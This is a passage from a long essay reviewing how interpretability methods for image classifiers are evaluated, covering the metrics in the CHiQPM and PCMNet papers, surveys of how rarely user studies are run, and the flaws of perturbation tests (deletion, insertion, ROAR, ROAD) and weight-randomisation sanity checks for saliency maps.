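| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 | 87.2 | 29.2 | 88.2 |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 93.0 | 23.4 | 93.2 |
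| QPM | 50 | 5 | 96.0 | 47.9 | 90.1 |
| CHiQPM | 50 | 5 | 99.9 | 75.0 | 88.1 |

The two columns of feature counts are the paper's measure of compactness. Fewer features should be easier to follow because people can only keep a few things in mind at once. But the designers choose both counts before the final training starts, so a good compactness score is a design decision rather than an experimental result.

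Contrastiveness measures whether features are clearly on or off. For each feature, the team fits two bell curves to its activations across the photographs, one for low values and one for high values, and calculates how much the curves overlap. The score is one minus the overlap, averaged over the features and given as a percentage. A high score is useful because a half-active feature is hard to interpret. But the score doesn't depend on what activates the feature, so a feature that was strongly active for both crests and snowy branches, and inactive otherwise, would score close to 100.

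CHiQPM's contrastiveness score of 99.9 is also partly a result of setting negative values to zero, as Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge. This step makes every inactive feature exactly zero, which narrows the lower curve to a spike that hardly overlaps with anything. When they left out both this step and the grounding loss, the score was 97.1. An ordinary Swin transformer (a newer type of image network) scores 98.3 on the same photographs with no changes to make it interpretable, so a high contrastiveness score does not show that a model is interpretable.

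Structural grounding compares the classifier with human descriptions of the birds. CUB comes with annotations of 312 attributes, such as the colour and pattern of each part of the bird. The team uses them to calculate how similar each pair of species is, $\psi^{\text{human}}$, and compares this with how much the two species overlap in the classifier's final layer, $\psi^{\text{model}}$, which for CHiQPM depends on how many features they share. The score covers only the species that are most alike according to the annotations (the top 25), which form the set $S$:

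$$\text{structural grounding} = \frac{\sum_{(c,c')\in S}\psi^{\text{model}}_{c,c'}}{\sum_{(c,c')\in S}\psi^{\text{human}}_{c,c'}}$$

PIP-Net scores 99.5 on contrastiveness but only 6.7 on structural grounding because its features tend to respond to a single species. Such a feature is clearly on or off, which raises contrastiveness, but two similar species then share almost no features, which lowers structural grounding. The ordinary network scores 34.0 on structural grounding, better than five of the six interpretable models. Norrenbrock and colleagues leave it out of the ranking, as is normal for a baseline, but if this measure is valid, most of these interpretable designs made the network less interpretable in this respect.

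CHiQPM's 75.0 is the most impressive score in the table. The model was trained without the attribute annotations, and it keeps a clear lead on three other networks, scoring between 53 and 69 when the best alternative scores between 35 and 45. The optimisation program forces about 100 pairs of species to share four of their five features, the most that two different species can share. But it picks those pairs by their similarity in the ordinary network, so the score would stay low if people saw no resemblance between them. However, the formula counts only species that ought to be alike, so a classifier's score wouldn't drop if it also gave a heron and a hummingbird nearly the same features.

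The last of the main measures, feature alignment, checks whether individual features match individual attributes. For each feature $d$ and attribute $a$, the team takes the feature's mean activation in photographs with the attribute, subtracts its mean in photographs without it, and divides by its overall mean. It keeps the best-matching attribute and averages over the $n$ features. For features whose lowest value is zero, this is

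$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_d \max_a \frac{\bar f_d(a)-\bar f_d(\text{not } a)}{\bar f_d}$$

CHiQPM scores 3.8 for alignment and QPM 1.9, but the measure partly reflects how rarely a feature activates, and the grounding loss makes features activate more rarely. Suppose a feature equals 1 in exactly those photographs that show a red eye, and 0 in all others. The match is perfect, but the feature scores 10 (1 divided by 0.1) if a tenth of the photographs show a red eye, and 2 if half do. The team tried four versions of the training, in which features were active 39.9%, 31.3%, 26.4% and 22.3% of the time, and alignment rose in the same order, from 3.0 to 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8. They suggest that features which activate less often stand for less abstract concepts. That may be right, but rarer activation would probably have raised the scores somewhat even if the concepts were no less abstract.

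The diversity column is the clearest example of how a score can follow the training objective. It measures whether a classifier's five most important features respond to different places in the image, which the penalty in the first stage of training encourages. CHiQPM ranks fifth of the seven interpretable designs, at 88.1. Doubling the penalty's weight raised the score to 96.5, which would have put it second, and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. On ImageNet, a weight twelve times as large raised diversity from 42.9 to 77.0. CHiQPM keeps the old weight in its main results to make comparison easier, which is fair, but a classifier's diversity rank clearly depends on an adjustable training setting.

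Norrenbrock and colleagues also report that 83.4% of CHiQPM's Grad-CAM heatmap falls on the bird, against 75.8% for the ordinary network, and treat this as a sign of faithfulness. This measure is closer to a test of plausibility, because if a network relied on a branch in the image, a faithful heatmap would highlight the branch and score badly.

None of these measures involved asking anyone to use an explanation. The paper states that it includes no research with human subjects and leaves such studies to future work. Yet its abstract describes the explanations as closer to how humans reason, and a table comparing ways of predicting sets of species marks interpretability only with ticks and crosses. According to the appendix, someone who had seen the explanation of the two cowbirds could also tell that the photograph with the pale eye would produce little activation. Forward simulation could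 test this claim about people. It may well be true, since a red eye is easy to look for, but the other 49 features in the full model may be less obvious.

### A second winner on the same birds

*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents PCMNet and claims that it "outperforms state-of-the-art methods in interpretability, stability, and robustness". PCMNet learns to divide an object into parts, such as wings or headlights, without labels for them. It groups the features of each part into clusters that serve as concepts, then classifies an image mainly by how close its parts are to the centres of those clusters.

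The paper measures explanation quality in four ways. Faithfulness is how much removing the most important concepts reduces accuracy. Stability is how similar the concepts remain when extracted from different subsets of the data. Consistency compares concept activations between images of the same class and between images of different classes. Sparseness is how unevenly the activations are spread over the concepts.

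PCMNet's claim to better interpretability depends on which metrics a reader considers important. It scores best on stability, and its concepts differ most between classes. Removing its most important concept lowers accuracy on the bird photographs by 54 points, against 9 to 25 points for four other models. But after five concepts are removed, PCMNet and PIP-Net are practically tied on birds, at 89.8 each, and PIP-Net is ahead on cars. PCMNet also has lower sparseness than ProtoPNet and PIP-Net on both datasets. Within a class, the ordinary network's activations are as consistent as PCMNet's on birds and far more consistent on cars, at 83 against 58.

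The faithfulness result is also hard to interpret. In these classifiers the concepts feed directly into the final score, so removing an important one will have an effect. The size of the drop largely reflects how much the decision depends on that one concept. A drop of 54 points suggests heavy dependence, which is slightly at odds with the paper's argument that PCMNet copes well with hidden parts because it draws on many concepts. Alehdaghi and colleagues report no test with people either.

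The CHiQPM and PCMNet papers both use the CUB bird dataset and compare their classifiers with PIP-Net. Both classifiers can be state of the art at once because the papers share no measure of interpretability and neither includes the other's classifier.

HyperAI's leaderboard *Interpretability Techniques For Deep Learning 1* ranks seven heatmap methods by insertion score, which measures how quickly the classifier's output rises as a computer adds pixels back in order of importance. RISE, which hides random parts of an image and averages the effects, comes first with 0.5703, followed by HSIC-Attribution with 0.5692. LIME and a version of SHAP both score 0.5246, and Grad-CAM scores 0.3721. The listing doesn't identify the classifier or the images and gives no margins of error, so the gap of 0.0011 between the top two may not reflect a real difference. Although its title refers to interpretability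 techniques in general, the leaderboard compares them on only one perturbation test.

These examples show that "state-of-the-art" can refer to many different results. In CHiQPM's abstract, it means that CHiQPM is the most accurate of the classifiers that count as interpretable, which assumes that they are interpretable. It could also mean that a design is the most compact, or that it has the best scores on particular functional metrics, as PCMNet and RISE do. Or it could mean that people do better with one classifier than another at some task, such as predicting its answers, which would be the most direct evidence if interpretability means being understandable to humans. None of these results implies the others. For example, the glm-saga classifier has five features per class, just like CHiQPM, but the lowest structural grounding in the table.

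### How common is this?

CHiQPM and PCMNet seem fairly typical. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 77% mainly proposed a new method and 56% tested faithfulness, while 11% defined their goal formally and 11% included a user study. About 17% proposed a new metric. Between 9% and 11% of papers at each conference in the main survey included a user study, compared with about 19% in a smaller sample from the 2025 meeting of CVPR, a large computer vision conference.

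These figures come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that answered 20 true-or-false questions about each paper. The questions covered what a paper claimed, not the quality of the work, so the 56% includes both weak and strong tests of faithfulness. The hand check covered only 25 answers, so the model's true rate of agreement with the researchers could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. This uncertainty matters most for the small percentages. If the model wrongly answered "true" for one paper in ten, those errors could account for most of the user studies. Its error rate was probably lower, since it found speech applications in fewer than 1% of papers, but I would read the 11% for user studies as "few" and not as a precise rate.

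Meike Nauta, who also led the work on PIP-Net, and her colleagues had earlier surveyed about 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few hand-picked examples that look convincing, and one in five tested explanations with users. Readers can't tell how many other examples the researchers passed over. The photograph of the cowbird with the pale eye is also anecdotal evidence, although CHiQPM's paper includes plenty of numbers too.

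Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Of these, 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. Three people read each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

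That headline figure is almost certainly too pessimistic. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and the published search terms don't include "user study", which is probably the most common name for this kind of experiment. A paper that mentioned its user study only by that name, or only in the main text, would count as having none. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to just 7%, but Nauta's survey suggests that the error could be larger. More tellingly, 109 of the 237 relevant papers mentioned human evaluation or feedback in their abstracts but didn't test their method on anyone. Some argued that a method explainable by design needed no such test.

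People who use explanation methods are not much more rigorous. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, about a recent project. Just over half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. To check that the explanations were correct, 44% compared them with expert knowledge, 35% used a quantitative metric and 12% ran a user study. Nearly a quarter hadn't checked, and most of that group assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge tests only whether it is plausible, and the misleading tumour heatmap would have passed that test.

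Even so, 76% said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. The sample is small and may over-represent enthusiasts. I still think their answer has some value, because people who debug models for a living sometimes find out whether a suggestion was useful.

### Forty-one ways to keep score

It would be wrong to conclude that the field lacks criteria. Nauta and colleagues proposed twelve properties of a good explanation, known as the Co-12:

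| Property | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the explanation is faithful to the model |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | Whether it distinguishes one answer from another |
| Covariate complexity | How complicated its features are |
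| Compactness | How short it is |
| Composition | How it is presented |
| Confidence | Whether it includes a measure of certainty |
| Context | Whether it suits the user's needs |
| Coherence | Whether it fits what people already know |
| Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it |

CHiQPM mostly measures compactness and coherence. Its contrastiveness score does not really measure contrastivity; the comparison of the two cowbirds comes closer. PCMNet measures correctness and various kinds of stability. Neither paper measures context, which would require testing with users.

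Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 publications, found 362 that introduced a functional metric or a variant of one, and sorted these publications into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly measure faithfulness. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a known or human-annotated answer, and the next largest, with 75, contains perturbation tests. Eight groups contain only one publication each. The review excluded papers that only applied existing metrics, so these counts don't show how often each kind of metric is used.

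Few of the metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good. A structural grounding score of 75.0 is better than 47.9, but nobody knows whether it is enough for a birdwatcher to follow the classifier's reasoning. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with random or naive ones, which at least gives a minimum score to beat. They also warn that evaluation is circular when a method optimises the quantity used to evaluate it. They were writing about other kinds of explanation, but the warning applies well to the diversity score.

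With 41 groups of metrics and no agreed way to choose among them, a team can nearly always find a metric on which its method wins. Even if two methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, each would win on about half of the metrics. A team can report a favorable metric without being dishonest, because it tends to report the properties it had in mind when it designed the method.

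### Should the definitions come first?

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods, though they don't ask anyone to stop developing them. They also consider several objections. Many existing methods may be so flawed that building a theory around them would waste effort, and it might be better to discard them and try something else. New methods can also help practitioners within months, while foundations may take years. And in deep learning itself, networks worked well long before anyone could explain why.

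It is hard to see how anyone could have written the right definitions of interpretability before building the methods. People found the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders only because they had built them and could compare them with random ones. Structural grounding, the most informative of CHiQPM's measures, came out of the work on QPM.

But Moshkovitz and colleagues have a good answer to the comparison with deep learning. Early image networks had no satisfactory theory, but everyone could see their error rates falling on shared test images. Explanation methods have no equivalent measure. CHiQPM and PCMNet have a dataset and a competing method in common, but no number shows which of the two models is easier to understand.

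They propose treating each metric as a hypothesis about a particular task and checking it against people doing that task. PIP-Net would be a good place to start because it does about as well as CHiQPM on contrastiveness but far worse on structural grounding. If volunteers could predict both classifiers' answers about equally well, that would be evidence against using structural grounding for this task. If they did much worse with PIP-Net, contrastiveness would be the metric to drop.

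## How do researchers test whether a heatmap shows what the classifier used?

In the cancer centre example, erasing parts of the X-ray showed that the heatmap over the tumour was unfaithful. Perturbation tests automate this kind of check across hundreds or thousands of images. Randomisation tests leave the image unchanged and scramble the classifier's weights. If the heatmap depends on what the classifier learned, scrambling the weights should change it. Papers that propose new heatmap methods now often report both tests, although critics have found serious faults in each.

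### Deleting a cardinal one patch at a time

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two best-known perturbation tests, deletion and insertion, alongside their heatmap method of the same name. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels or patches from most to least important according to the heatmap.
2. Record the probability that the classifier gives its answer on the untouched image.
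3. Replace the top-ranked patch with a plain colour and record the probability again.
4. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left of the image.
5. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose a photograph of a cardinal has four patches, which a heatmap ranks in the order head, body, tail, snow. As the patches disappear in that order, the probability of "cardinal" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and finally 0.1. Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area is a quarter of the sum of the average heights:

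$$0.25\left(\frac{0.9+0.5}{2}+\frac{0.5+0.3}{2}+\frac{0.3+0.2}{2}+\frac{0.2+0.1}{2}\right)=0.375$$

Deleting the same patches in the opposite order gives scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, for an area of 0.625. A low area is better because it means the score depended heavily on the top-ranked patches.

Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the patches back, most important first, so a larger area is better. If "empty" means plain grey in both tests, insertion for the first ranking gives 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The images are the same as in the reversed deletion, but in the opposite order, so the area is again 0.625.

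The insertion and deletion tests replace hidden pixels differently. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier can classify an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon, so for insertion they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpen it. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained from its surroundings. They preferred both tests to comparing heatmaps with boxes drawn by people, since a classifier may well recognise a car partly by the road.

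The two tests also favour different heatmaps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a spread-out heatmap tends to do better on insertion, because it brings in useful secondary evidence early, while a sharp one does better on deletion. The paper uses this to explain why RISE, whose heatmaps are smooth, does so well on insertion. It prefers deletion, which starts from the real image and stays close to it for a while, whereas its version of insertion starts from a black square. Studies also stop at different points. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists some that use only the top 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. An insertion score therefore means little unless the study also reports the fill and the stopping point.

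### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

Other perturbation tests don't trace a whole curve. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) set out three of them in a common notation in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Let $x$ be the input and $s(x)$ the classifier's score for the class it chose. Let $R$ be the parts the explanation selects as important, such as the top two patches of a heatmap. $x^{R}$ is the input with only those parts left, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input with those parts removed.

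$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when only the selected parts remain so, confusingly, a low value is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when the selected parts are removed, so a high value is good. Suppose the full image scores 0.9 and the selected parts are the cardinal's head and body. If keeping only those two patches gives a score of 0.7 and removing them gives 0.3, sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Researchers first used both measures on text, where the parts are words, but they resemble the image tests. A deletion curve amounts to measuring comprehensiveness for every possible number of patches, and an insertion curve amounts to doing the same for sufficiency.

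All of these use only the order of the patches. Infidelity also tests the size of the numbers in an attribution:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution, a list with one number for each part of the input. $I$ is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution $\mu$ that the researcher chooses, and $x - I$ is the input after the change. The product $\phi^{\top} I$ is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, calculated by multiplying each number in $\phi$ by the change to its part and adding up the results. The square brackets contain the actual drop, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many random changes. A perfect attribution has an infidelity of zero.

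For the cardinal, suppose a visible patch counts as 1 and a hidden one as 0, and the attributions are 0.4 for the head, 0.2 for the body, and 0.1 each for the tail and the snow. Hiding the head and body should then lower the score by 0.6. It does, so the error is zero. Doubling all four attributions leaves the deletion and insertion curves unchanged, but the predicted drop becomes 1.2, which is more than the entire score, and the squared error for this change is 0.36.

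Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A more basic problem is that all three rely on the classifier's score for an altered image.

### Most of the drop may come from the damage

Classifiers learn from ordinary photographs, so a photograph with grey squares in it is out of distribution. If the score falls after a deletion, the classifier may have lost the evidence it was using, or it may be handling an unfamiliar image badly.

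Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy can fall because altered images are unfamiliar to a network. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. They then trained the same kind of network from scratch on photographs altered in this way, and it reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images.

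Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a heatmap for every training and test image and replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network on the altered training images, measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat the process for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. A heatmap method counts as good if removing its top-ranked pixels greatly reduces the new network's accuracy. The test takes a lot of computation, as they made 540 altered datasets from three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each setting.

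The three basic methods they tested all did worse than picking pixels at random, on every collection and at every level of removal. The simplest, the gradient, measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network but discards negative values along the way. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients while the image fades in from black, then multiplies by the pixel values. Averaging the heatmaps from several noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. But squaring the values before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, did far better than random. The experiment didn't include Grad-CAM or LIME, so it doesn't show that heatmaps in general are no better than chance.

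### Is ROAR testing the classifier or the photographs?

One objection to ROAR is that it scores a heatmap using a retrained network instead of the one the heatmap was supposed to explain. Suppose a classifier recognises cardinals only by their crests, and a faithful heatmap highlights the crest. After ROAR erases the crests, the new network can learn to use the red plumage instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful heatmap gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can cause this. They suggest watching for a sudden drop in accuracy at higher levels of removal, when the last redundant features are erased.

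The ROAR paper's own demonstration shows how much retraining can change the result. It used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested a deliberately bad ranking that put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone. The paper presents this as a success for ROAR, but all 16 features shared a source of noise, and the original linear model could use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel it out. If it did, the test without retraining correctly showed that the model relied on those features, while ROAR correctly showed that the label could be predicted without them.

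Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a heatmap can score better on ROAR after losing all its information about the classifier. Their proof uses a two-pixel image in which the first pixel determines the label and the second is noise. If a bad classifier relies on the second pixel, a faithful heatmap highlights it, but erasing that pixel doesn't lower a retrained network's accuracy. A rule that highlights the first pixel whatever the classifier does gets a perfect score.

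They also found a version of the problem in real photographs. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the classifier, since the blur is the same for every classifier, yet blurred heatmaps scored better on ROAR than the originals in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring seems to help because it makes ROAR erase solid regions instead of scattered dots, and solid regions are harder to reconstruct from their surroundings. On the CUB bird photographs, erasing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while erasing one random rectangle of the same total size left it with 28%. This may partly explain why the two SmoothGrad relatives did well, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

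ROAR has another flaw that works in the opposite direction. If a heatmap neatly covers a bird, the erased area has the outline of a bird, and the retrained network can learn to recognise that outline. Rong and colleagues pointed this out in 2022 and proposed ROAD, "remove and debias", which fills each missing pixel with a blend of its neighbours plus a little noise. This hides the outline and looks natural enough that retraining is unnecessary, so ROAD tests the original classifier and needs much less computation than ROAR. However, it still favours solid regions. Song and colleagues found that blurring the heatmaps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

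### Black patches and breast scans

With a vision transformer, researchers can remove part of an image without filling the gap with a replacement colour. The model cuts the image into patches and repeatedly combines information across them, a step called attention. Attention masking excludes chosen patches from this step, so they don't affect the answer.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared this with ordinary fills on breast MRI scans. The dataset had 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Of these, 792 were used for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier was right only 57% of the time and found only 53% of the malignant cases.

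The team made heatmaps for the test scans by several methods and ran the deletion test with four kinds of removal. Black and white meant values well outside the range of any real scan, and "darkest" meant the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The areas for a random ranking and three of the methods were as follows, with lower values better:

| Ranking | Black | Darkest | White | Attention masking |
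|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats the random ranking by only 0.008, well within the margin of error, and HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) does slightly worse than random. Taken alone, these results would suggest that none of these heatmaps had anything to do with the classifier. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead grows to 0.176, which alone would suggest that it is quite faithful.

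The last column is probably closer to the truth. The areas for black patches are all near one third, about what a classifier with three classes would average if it had stopped responding to the scan. So a few black patches may have ruined the classifier's answer wherever they were, in which case no heatmap could have done better than random. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking partly because it separates the methods more clearly, but that is weaker evidence because a bad test can also produce large differences. A transformer trained on complete scans may also respond oddly when patches are missing.

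Some of Grad-CAM's lead comes from distinguishing one class from another. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its heatmaps over all three classes, its area with attention masking rose to 0.475, not much better than random. They argue that the classifier's low accuracy doesn't matter, because a heatmap should reflect what a classifier did whether or not it was right. That is correct by definition, but they accept that the methods might rank differently for a stronger classifier.

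The effect also occurs with semiconductor wafers. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested four wafer classifiers, explaining three with Grad-CAM and one with an attention-based method. The order of the classifiers' scores reversed when the team blurred the patches instead of blacking them out. They conclude that a faithfulness score describes a combination of classifier, heatmap method and fill, not the heatmap method alone.

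### Training a heatmap to pass

If deletion and insertion are good measures of faithfulness, it makes sense to look for the heatmap that scores highest on them. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with a method called Ra-NEM. They start from the fact that the insertion area is essentially an average:

$$\text{insertion area} \approx \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s\big(x^{R_k}\big)$$

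Here $d$ is the number of pixels, and $R_k$ contains the $k$ pixels that the heatmap ranks highest. Computing every term would take too long, but a few random values of $k$ give a fair estimate.

Ra-NEM keeps the classifier fixed and trains a second network to turn the classifier's internal features into a heatmap. For each training image, it picks a random $k$, keeps the $k$ pixels with the highest heatmap values, and replaces the rest with black, blur or random noise. It then runs the classifier on the altered image and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the classifier's original answer. Choosing the top $k$ pixels is an all-or-nothing step that ordinary training can't handle, so Ra-NEM adds random noise to the ranking and uses a smooth approximation. The trained network produces a heatmap in one pass, which makes it faster than any of the methods it was compared with.

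Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 photographs and tested it on another 1,000, using the insertion area minus the deletion area as the score. Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It ranked first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 less than RISE, the top method. They suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts a heatmap from what it learned in training and never checks it against the classifier for the image in question.

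A high score obtained this way is still informative, because the insertion score comes from an unaltered classifier, unlike CHiQPM's diversity score, which designers can raise with a penalty on the features. If the top tenth of the pixels in Ra-NEM's heatmap restores the classifier's confidence on a new photograph, those pixels are enough to produce the answer, at least against that background.

The background still matters, because the second network learned which pixels produce high scores on images with black, blurred or noisy surroundings, and the test used black and blur again. It could have learned to select regions whose outlines suit the classifier, like the oval that looks like a balloon, although nothing in the results shows that it did. Møller and colleagues checked that Ra-NEM stayed ahead of RISE and Integrated Gradients on one classifier when they changed the fill, but Ra-NEM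 had trained on all three fills they used. They also measured how much of an image they had to black out before the classifier changed its answer, which for ResNet50 was 17% with Ra-NEM and 24% with RISE. This is encouraging, but black was one of the training fills. A better test would use a fill that Ra-NEM had never encountered, such as the realistic tissue that a generative model produced in the audit of Sybil.

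Any single heatmap is also limited because it ranks patches in one fixed order. The best one patch to keep might be the bird's head, while the best two might be its wings, and no single ranking can match both. Ra-NEM is guaranteed to aim for the best set of every size only if each best set contains the smaller ones. Møller and colleagues admit that this assumption is unrealistic for many classifiers, but point out that anyone who draws a single heatmap makes it too.

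*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* trains the classifier itself so that its explanations score well. A better score could then mean that the classifier has become easier to explain, or just that it responds more predictably to missing pixels, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Scrambling the weights

Randomisation tests don't alter the images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a heatmap looks the same for a trained classifier and for one with random weights, it can't show anything the classifier learned. They had noticed that some popular heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any classifier.

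In the main version of the test, researchers replaced the network's weights with random values one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In another version, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. This network could only memorise the training images and did no better than guessing on new ones, so its heatmaps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

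The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's output by Grad-CAM's. Their heatmaps barely changed even when every weight in the network was random. This was unwelcome because Guided Backpropagation produces crisp, attractive pictures.

After the team randomized several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative values no longer matched those of the original. The rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high when the team ignored the signs and dropped to zero almost immediately when they included them. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced this kind of resemblance to the multiplication by pixel values, which copies the structure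 of the picture into the heatmap whatever the weights are, so the heatmap's brightness partly reflects the picture itself.

### Should a heatmap change completely?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that Guided Backpropagation may have failed because of the images. A picture of a handwritten digit on a blank background has nothing to highlight except the digit, so a good heatmap of a trained classifier will highlight it. A heatmap of a random network may highlight it too, because the network responds to whatever is there. ImageNet photographs are less extreme, but they often have one object in the middle.

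They therefore built tasks in which a trained network and a random one should use different features. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label was the class of only one, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random network. The method passed similar tests with digits and shapes, so its heatmaps depend on the classifier at least sometimes. The evidence is a few example pictures, but that is enough to refute the claim that the method never responds to the weights.

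This is only a partial defence of Guided Backpropagation. Its heatmap for an ordinary photograph of a single bird may be correct, but if a random network would have produced the same heatmap, the viewer learns nothing about the classifier from it. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test is too weak a basis for choosing between methods, since both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass it on suitable tasks.

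Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the amount of change as a score. Researchers often measure the similarity of two heatmaps with a formula called SSIM, which compares each patch $a$ of one heatmap with the matching patch $b$ of the other:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{c+2\,\bar a\,\bar b}{c+\bar a^{2}+\bar b^{2}}\times\frac{c'+2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)}{c'+\mathrm{var}(a)+\mathrm{var}(b)}$$

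Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average values in the two patches, "var" is the variance within a patch, and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The covariance, $\mathrm{cov}(a,b)$, measures how much the patches vary together. For two heatmaps of pure noise it is close to zero, so the similarity is also close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that generated new random noise each time, without using the classifier, would therefore score better than nearly every other method. Gradients in deep networks are very noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well.

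Binder and colleagues also object that a faithful heatmap shouldn't change completely when only some layers are scrambled. When they scrambled only the later layers of VGG-16, the early layers still worked, but hardly responded to smooth areas such as the surface of a lake. The later layers therefore couldn't use the lake, whether their weights were trained or random, so a faithful heatmap should leave it dark in both cases. In ResNet-34, connections that skip over a layer carry much of the signal past it unchanged. Scrambling one such layer left the network's class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should also stay much the same.

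Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a perturbation test that blurred the most highly ranked regions. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method some of the team had helped invent, clearly beat the gradient methods on the perturbation test but did worse on randomisation. This comparison isn't decisive, because the perturbation test used blurred patches without retraining and so has the faults described above, and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random pixels on ROAR. But their arguments about noise and unscrambled layers don't depend on it. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check of whether the heatmap responds to the weights at all.

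Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. One version averages the heatmaps from several slightly altered copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the influence of noise. The other measures complexity instead of similarity, and a heatmap passes if it becomes more complex after all the weights are scrambled. A method that always printed noise should fail this version, since its heatmaps would already be highly complex. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), an earlier account of the work, reports that both changes made the test more reliable.

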